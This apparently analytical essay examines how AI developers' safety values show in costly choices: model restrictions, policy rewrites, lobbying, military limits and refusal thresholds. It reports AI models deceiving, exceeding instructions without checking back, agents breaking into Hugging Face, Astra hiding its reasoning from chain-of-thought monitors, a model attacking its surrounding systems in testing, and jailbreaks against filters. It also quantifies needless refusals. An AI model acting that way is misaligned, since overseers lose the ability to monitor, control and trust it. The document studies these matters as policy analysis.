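Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. The announcement may have helped Anthropic's partners too. Google Cloud offered Mythos Preview to selected customers and presented it as proof of its commitment to giving them the leading models. Anthropic may have been motivated by both safety and publicity, so an observer can only ask how much safety contributed to the decision. The two motives lead to different predictions about its details.

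| Detail | If safety mattered most | If publicity or pricing mattered most | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it restricts | Dangerous abilities | Whatever customers want most | The whole model in April; mainly high-risk requests since June |
| Who gets access | Those best placed to repair software, including some who can pay little | The biggest spenders | Mostly large companies, but also the Linux Foundation and infrastructure operators |
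| Price of the restricted version | Close to that of the public version | A lasting premium | A high price in April; one listed price for version 5.1 |
| When it widens access | When safeguards are good enough | When a rival catches up or partners stop spending | After two months, with added safeguards |

The first and third rows support the safety explanation. If Anthropic had wanted to profit from scarcity, it would have had little reason to sell Fable to everyone with most of the model's abilities intact. It also would not have charged approved organisations the same as the public, if the single price on mythos.one applies to both.

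The list of partners is less helpful for inferring Anthropic's values, because Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft maintain much of the software that hackers would attack but are also the customers any AI company would most like to have. The timing is ambiguous too, because two months gave Anthropic time to improve its safeguards and its rivals time to catch up.

Dated internal records would settle much of this. If Anthropic set the launch date after the safeguards passed their tests in early June, safety probably determined the timing. If it had already chosen the date in April to suit a sales plan, the safeguards just had to be finished by then. Anthropic's decisions on applications for access to Mythos would also help. A company selling exclusivity would be unlikely to reject a rich customer with weak security, or to accept a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

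### What OpenAI delayed in 2026

OpenAI's decision to drop its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as publicity, because the Wall Street Journal reported it first, on 28 September 2026, and the company then confirmed it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

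OpenAI could have released the model with closer monitoring, offered it to a few customers, or kept training it. Instead it cancelled the release, which is rarer than adding safeguards and launching.

OpenAI's sacrifice was real but limited. It was still selling GPT-6 Astra, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. In that time, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra cost customers 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra.

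Deception also makes a model a worse product. A business that pays an AI agent to write software does not want it to lie about its work or change files it was told to leave alone. Safety and product quality were both reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision does not show which mattered more to the developer. How a developer handles a model that is skilled at hacking is a better test of how much it values safety, because many customers want that skill.

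On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had already stopped some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

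OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is unusual in quantifying part of the burden of the company's precautions. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also described "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure, and expected the new safeguards to interrupt customers' legitimate work at first.

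This caution did not prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September despite problems with monitoring it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. At launch, it admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling this text and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model even though it called readable reasoning a core goal of its research.

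OpenAI had an argument for doing so. Those failures came mostly from tests in which someone had instructed the model to hide, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor elsewhere. One test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI had built it from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

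As with the EPA and benzene, what a developer accepts and what it refuses put rough limits on how much it values a goal. OpenAI was willing to pause training for two weeks and spend heavily on monitoring, but not to delay the launch until Astra's reasoning was as easy to monitor as its predecessor's. The upper limit is loose because nobody knows whether that would have taken a month or several years.

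Restricted access was also brief, except for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

### Constraints that look like caution

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching Fable 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had ordered the company on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using the two models. An outsider who saw only the dates might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had found a danger and acted on it at great expense.

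The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards on hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

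The withdrawal itself is therefore not evidence of Anthropic's values. Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, but it may have had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. Its conduct before the order is better evidence. It had chosen to sell the model, and it would probably have continued because it considered the flaw narrow.

The government also put pressure on OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported on 26 June that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. To an outside observer, a launch on those terms looks much like Project Glasswing. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill has strong reasons to agree.

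A shortage of computing capacity can look like caution. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covered this along with a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. Both events meant that OpenAI was slowing down, but they had different causes. OpenAI gave the true reason for closing sign-ups, but a developer that wanted to look careful could have called the shortage a safety measure.

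Legal risk is harder to separate from concern for users. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against developers, including OpenAI and Google, over deaths that families blame on chatbots. A delay alone doesn't show whether a developer held a model back because of its lawyers or its safety team. But a developer that fears only lawsuits would become less cautious if courts or legislators limited its liability.

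Timing can sometimes rule out a constraint as the reason for a decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before the Commerce Department's order, so the order cannot explain that decision. An observer can also check whether a developer does more than it has to, or keeps a restriction after the pressure to impose it ends.

### Use inside the company

A developer's staff usually use a model before the public does, and may keep using one that is never released. Allowing internal use is a separate decision from public release and has its own risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

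Withholding a model from the public protects against malicious users, but not against a model that exceeds its instructions on the developer's own computers. A company that refuses to sell a powerful model while its researchers use it to build the next one loses revenue but may gain ground on its rivals. An observer therefore needs to know whether staff were using the model before crediting the company with restraint.

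In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use "before broad internal use rather than after". The following month, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools, such as web access or the ability to run code. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. New rules required monitoring of all training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. When the system raises its most serious type of alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

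The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra partly concerned internal use, as did the alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. Jain said development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or with customers. OpenAI adopted most of these measures only after the Hugging Face attack, so they are better evidence of how it reacts to an embarrassing failure than of a long-standing priority.

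The Astra system card gives few details about internal deployment. Its section on the subject fills less than a page, while the one on monitoring fills about 28, though other sections contain relevant results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, for example, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as its predecessor's. That is an improvement, but a reader would also need to know how many flags OpenAI was willing to accept.

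Less is public about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal use, but found it unclear who at the company could stop a deployment independently of the executives. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to deployment decisions. METR examined Opus 5.5 for Anthropic for a public launch, but the examination was also relevant to internal use.

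Outsiders would learn a great deal from knowing when a developer finished each important test and when its staff first got the model. If a developer requires more testing before customers use a model than before its own engineers do, it probably worries more about lawsuits and bad press than about losing control of the model.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer gives up more control by releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, than by offering any other form of access. Anyone can then download the model, run it, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos would be impossible with published weights, because anyone could turn Fable into something close to Mythos.

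OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025. Particle's *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that this was the second delay in four weeks, and that the reason Altman gave was to allow more time to review high-risk areas. OpenAI may instead have wanted to avoid looking weak beside Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released that same week.

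OpenAI used the delay before the August release to train a version of the model for misuse and test how dangerous that version was. This test addresses the specific danger of a release that cannot be undone, and it would not improve the model's ranking against Kimi K2. It therefore supports the reason Altman gave, although OpenAI may also have improved the model's performance during the delay.

Openness can also cost a developer little revenue, as it did at Meta. For years the company published the weights of its Llama models, which many people took as a sign of generosity or of indifference to misuse. In an open letter of July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. Free models could even hurt rivals that charged for theirs. Meta's openness in those years was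 therefore only weak evidence that it valued sharing above profit.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, and said that it hoped to open later versions. By then Meta was spending enormous sums on AI and had more reason to want a return, so commercial interest could explain the change as well as caution could.

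The two explanations lead to different predictions about which models Meta will keep closed. If Meta is worried about misuse, it should name in advance the test results that rule out publication, and keep publishing the weights of models that score safely below them. If it wants revenue, it should withhold any model that customers will pay for, even a harmless one, and publish mainly those it cannot sell.

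## Do published commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

Several developers have stated in advance, in their safety frameworks, which test results would stop a release. This gives observers something to check later. Such a commitment is informative mainly when the developer would have acted differently without it.

Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that adds more than 5% to the probability of a serious cyberattack, and its next four models each add 1%. It keeps the promise four times, but it would have released those models without the promise too. If the fifth model adds 6%, the developer has to give up the launch, break the promise or rewrite it.

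Rewriting a promise is itself a decision, and its timing helps to interpret it. Managers who raise a limit years before any model comes near it may have learned more about the risk, but if they raise it a week before a launch, the launch probably influenced the decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with safeguards that had to be ready first. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

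Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed stricter security. This standard protects a model's weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the world's risk. In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

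Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It made the reasoning in the footnote central. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stricter measures are recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

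Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak protections is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

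In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave unclear results and finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for the highest levels of danger. The research organisation RAND had written that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

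The policy's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

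This argument is reasonable but not new. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and the footnote shows that it had thought about careless ones before 2026. By 2026, however, its models were approaching the thresholds, so a pause had become a realistic prospect. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a situation that would require it to stop while others raced ahead, which means it changed the promise before it had to keep or break it.

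Anthropic had already relaxed the policy in May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its log of changes. Perhaps it was, since any company would struggle to guard against its most trusted engineers, but the timing was convenient because the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

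The log also contains evidence that the policy influenced the company's behaviour. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, which suggests that it was tracking its compliance closely. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

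### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for the automation of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the disclosure through three versions of the company's share offer. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

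The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. That is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic also expected to have to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. Under the current policy, it plans to log all critical development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports for outsiders to review. These plans involve a lot of work, but Anthropic can continue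 training before completing them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two versions define the threshold differently. Anthropic had also never worked out the details of the old policy's security standard for this level, which was the most expensive part of the original promise.

METR had already examined how close Anthropic was to the threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

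Outsiders can't check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust either Anthropic or METR about the one threshold that Anthropic has declared met based on forecasts.

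Anthropic did not rewrite the threshold in response, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy (Anthropic, 2026). In that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even when neither of its two promises to delay applies. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something, but a company can still use its discretion to be cautious. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to work on safeguards, according to CyberScoop (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its shares rose on the news, however, as Nolan reported (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

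### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their commitments depend on competitors about a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The table compares the three developers.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower (2023) | Release a highly capable model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm; may relax this if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards (2025) | A careless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
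| Google DeepMind | If safeguards are not ready, put development or release on hold, or take other precautions (2024) | Adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections (2025) | Some safeguards do little for society unless all developers use them |
| Anthropic | Pause training until the required security is in place (2025) | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are better protected (2026) | If one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace |

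OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets conditions for relaxing a requirement in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

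The 2025 framework also changed what OpenAI rates, from the risk that remains after safeguards to a model's abilities. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would not continue developing a model whose remaining risk was critical. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking therefore doesn't prove that releasing it would have broken the old rule, but OpenAI would have had to argue under that rule that its safeguards lowered the risk by two levels, from critical to medium.

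Google DeepMind's original promise was already loose, because the company could take other precautions instead of stopping development. Its framework has since expanded to cover manipulation and models that work against their developers. The frameworks now cover more dangers but contain weaker commitments about when development will stop.

Under the competitor clauses, the least careful developer could weaken the safeguards of all the others. If a fourth developer released a very dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both have grounds to relax their requirements, and Anthropic's promises to delay would probably not apply.

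### Two scorecards

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered topics including testing by simulated attackers, sharing information about risks, and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them.

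A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time.

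The companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where they averaged 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

The other 11 may still protect their models. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, and most of the commitments did not oblige them to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed compliance because they could not verify it and because the companies had made their promises publicly. They also point out that the public cannot tell whether the commitments changed what the companies did. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a commitment constrained a company.

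For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain from A+ to F, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Information sharing |
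| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, yet these four had the best grades for their safety frameworks. Developers with no framework avoided this criticism because they had nothing to weaken. The index also reports that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring public messages did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

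OpenAI ranks first on Wang and colleagues' scorecard with 83%, and second on the institute's with a C. The scores can differ this much because the scorecards measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had shown that it did certain things at all, so a company could earn the point for safety evaluations by publishing any adequate one. The institute's reviewers judged how good the measures were. They objected, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that none of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators covers. The reviewers also considered lawsuits, military work and lobbying, and their evidence is 17 months more recent.

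The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer may therefore lose marks just for disagreeing with the institute. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

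A severe panel would probably lower every company's grades, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades. But Mistral's objection, if correct, would affect the ranking too. Because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

### Public positions and lobbying

Supporting a particular bill is more informative about a developer's values than calling for regulation in general, because the bill would impose specific duties on the developer, while a general call requires little of it.

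In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

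Altman had also called for a federal agency, so the two positions are consistent. But if OpenAI's real aim was federal rules, it should have gone on to push for strong ones. Instead, in March 2025, it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That proposal is much weaker than licensing, and it supports the institute's criticism. OpenAI may have concluded that licensing had become politically hopeless, but it didn't have to ask for protection from state laws as well.

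Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. In July 2024, it asked legislators to drop a provision letting the state penalise developers before harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that became law and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already had one, so complying took less new work for Anthropic than for rivals without one.

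In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for much stricter federal legislation, including outside evaluators working inside companies, mandatory testing and audits, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic says it is close to the point where such a limit would matter, so the law would restrict it sooner than most companies. But a speed limit for everyone also protects whichever company is ahead. An observer would learn more from how Anthropic lobbies on the details of an actual bill, such as where to set the limit and who enforces it.

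Political donations are also evidence of a developer's values. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early funder of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donation is weaker evidence because it was personal.

### Military use

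Several developers once banned military uses of their models. They gave up little by doing so while armed forces had no great use for chatbots. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed their rules between 2024 and 2026, as the models became more useful and governments began to offer contracts.

OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. Later that year, Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Google may have sincerely changed its view, but it dropped the pledge when the ban had begun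 to cost money.

Anthropic kept two limits when they became expensive. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and in late February 2026 Anthropic refused and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

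The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened much more of its business than the one contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting rulings. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

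The refusal is among the best evidence of Anthropic's operative values, because the company could have kept the contract by giving in, and a rival was willing to take its place. The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable publicity, but the company could hardly have counted on that to outweigh the anger of its own government.

The two limits allow much other military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in that case. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

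His answer shows how narrow the limits are. It also raises doubts about how well Anthropic can enforce them, because a developer that does not know how a customer uses its model cannot be sure that the customer stays within them. Anthropic's willingness to lose a contract over the limits is not evidence that it can monitor compliance.

### Did the promises ever govern behaviour?

Cynics can argue that the weakened commitments never affected what developers did. On this view, developers promised to pause because the promise made them look responsible and required no sacrifice at the time, and they removed it when keeping it might have required one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

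If the cynics are right, we should expect developers to loosen their rules shortly before the rules begin to constrain them. We should also expect them to keep only the safeguards that are cheap or help sales, and to miss voluntary goals that conflict with a launch. We should not expect new laws or more careful competitors to lead them to restore the old promises.

A more charitable view is that developers meant what they wrote and revised it as they learned more and competition grew. If so, we would expect them to tighten some rules while loosening others, and to keep burdensome commitments when the original reasons still apply. We would also expect them to support laws that bind them along with everyone else, and to return to stricter promises once their rivals accept the same limits.

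The timing of Anthropic's policy edits favours the cynical view that it loosens commitments when they become hard to keep. It narrowed its security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard, and as its models approached the higher thresholds, it dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic said it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it rewrote the policy before reaching levels where the costs might be far higher.

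Other evidence fits the charitable view better. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company has also met some of its new voluntary goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that one goal was to become better than all the participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. However, this took research and did not require delaying a launch, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if safety work conflicted with one.

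Many Anthropic employees evidently believed in the old promise. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees explaining on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. This makes it less likely that the promise was made cynically, but outsiders who trusted those assurances have reason to feel misled, whatever the employees intended.

Neither view alone easily explains Anthropic's two decisions of late February 2026. Within a few days, it gave up its general promise to pause and refused to give up its limits on military use. One possible explanation is that keeping each commitment threatened something different. Anthropic lost money and political goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, but it could go on building the most advanced models. With a long pause, it could have lost its place at the frontier, which Amodei considers important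 to the company's mission. He argues that a developer can do more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices when it is ahead. If so, Anthropic values its limits on military use more than government revenue, and staying at the frontier more than a unilateral pause.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can still be tested. Under them, it should stop and catch up if all its close competitors demonstrate stronger protections for their most capable models than it has. On the charitable view, it will, because its main reason for dropping the general promise, that careless rivals would race ahead, would no longer apply. If Anthropic rewrote the policy again instead, the cynics would have a much stronger case.

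## What do refusal policies show?

A developer may have to decide whether to pause only once in several years, but its models answer or refuse requests all day. Each refusal reflects the developer's earlier choices about which requests to refuse, how certain to be before refusing, and how much to spend on distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### The layers behind a refusal

Four layers can produce a refusal or penalise a forbidden request, and they differ greatly in cost.

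- A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the product. The developer enforces it mainly by suspending accounts.
- The behaviour specification describes how the model should respond to difficult requests.
- Training is meant to make the model behave as the specification describes, though it does so imperfectly.
- Separate filters, usually smaller AI models, scan requests and answers and block what the main model would have let through.

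A usage policy costs little to write, so any developer can publish a long list of forbidden uses. Filters are expensive because they run on every conversation they protect. When Anthropic tested an early set in January 2025, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A developer that accepts the expense and the extra refusals gives better evidence of concern about misuse than one that only prohibits it in a policy.

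A specification can also leave out much of what a developer does. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that it deals with spam and scams mainly outside the model, because the harm depends on how people use the model's text.

The Model Spec shows more clearly which rules OpenAI will relax, because it gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules, which no customer can override, include those on weapons, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI put its rule against erotica one level lower, so that it could make exceptions for particular products. Businesses that build on the model can change the rule on medical and financial advice, and users can ask the model to insult them.

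### Two kinds of mistake

OpenAI tells its models to describe common shoplifting methods to someone who wants to prevent theft, but to refuse advice on getting away with it. It concedes that a thief could misuse the description, but considers it impractical to withhold everything that might be misused. Under any policy, a model will refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones, and with a given filter a developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

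The developer's choice between them implies a price, as in this example with invented numbers. A filter estimates the probability that each biology request is harmful, and the developer refuses every request above a threshold *t*. Let *H* be the cost of answering a harmful request and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. For a request exactly at the threshold, answering has an expected cost of *t* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *t*) × *R*. If the developer is content with its threshold, the two are equal, so

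*H* ÷ *R* = (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*

Suppose that 200 of 100,000 requests are harmful.

| Threshold for refusing | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Implied cost of one harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 500 | 60 | 9 needless refusals |
| 1% | 2,500 | 20 | 99 needless refusals |
| 0.1% | 7,500 | 10 | 999 needless refusals |

A developer that chooses 1% acts as if one harmful answer were as bad as 99 needless refusals. Moving from 10% to 1% adds 50 needless refusals for each additional harmful request it stops. Moving from 1% to 0.1% would add 500.

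As with release decisions, inferring how bad managers consider a harmful answer requires knowing what they believe about the risks. If they think the filter exaggerates every risk tenfold, they are treating a harmful answer as about ten times worse than the table suggests.

If the developer spent more on a better filter, it might stop the same 180 harmful requests while refusing only 500 harmless ones. A low refusal rate can come from indifference to harm or from heavy investment in accuracy. To tell which, an observer needs to know both how often harmful requests get through and how often harmless ones are refused.

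### What the main developers refuse

The table compares the written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rules come from the October 2025 Model Spec, except for its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Anthropic's come from its usage policy, Claude's constitution and the safeguards on its products.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | No detailed steps towards a weapon, whatever the stated purpose; general facts allowed | No serious help towards weapons that could kill many people; filters on high-risk requests |
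| Cybersecurity | No help with illegal acts; approved defenders can do more advanced work | No help with damaging attacks; approved organisations get a more permissive model |
| Sexual content | No erotica, except where the context makes it appropriate, such as art or science | No sexually explicit content |
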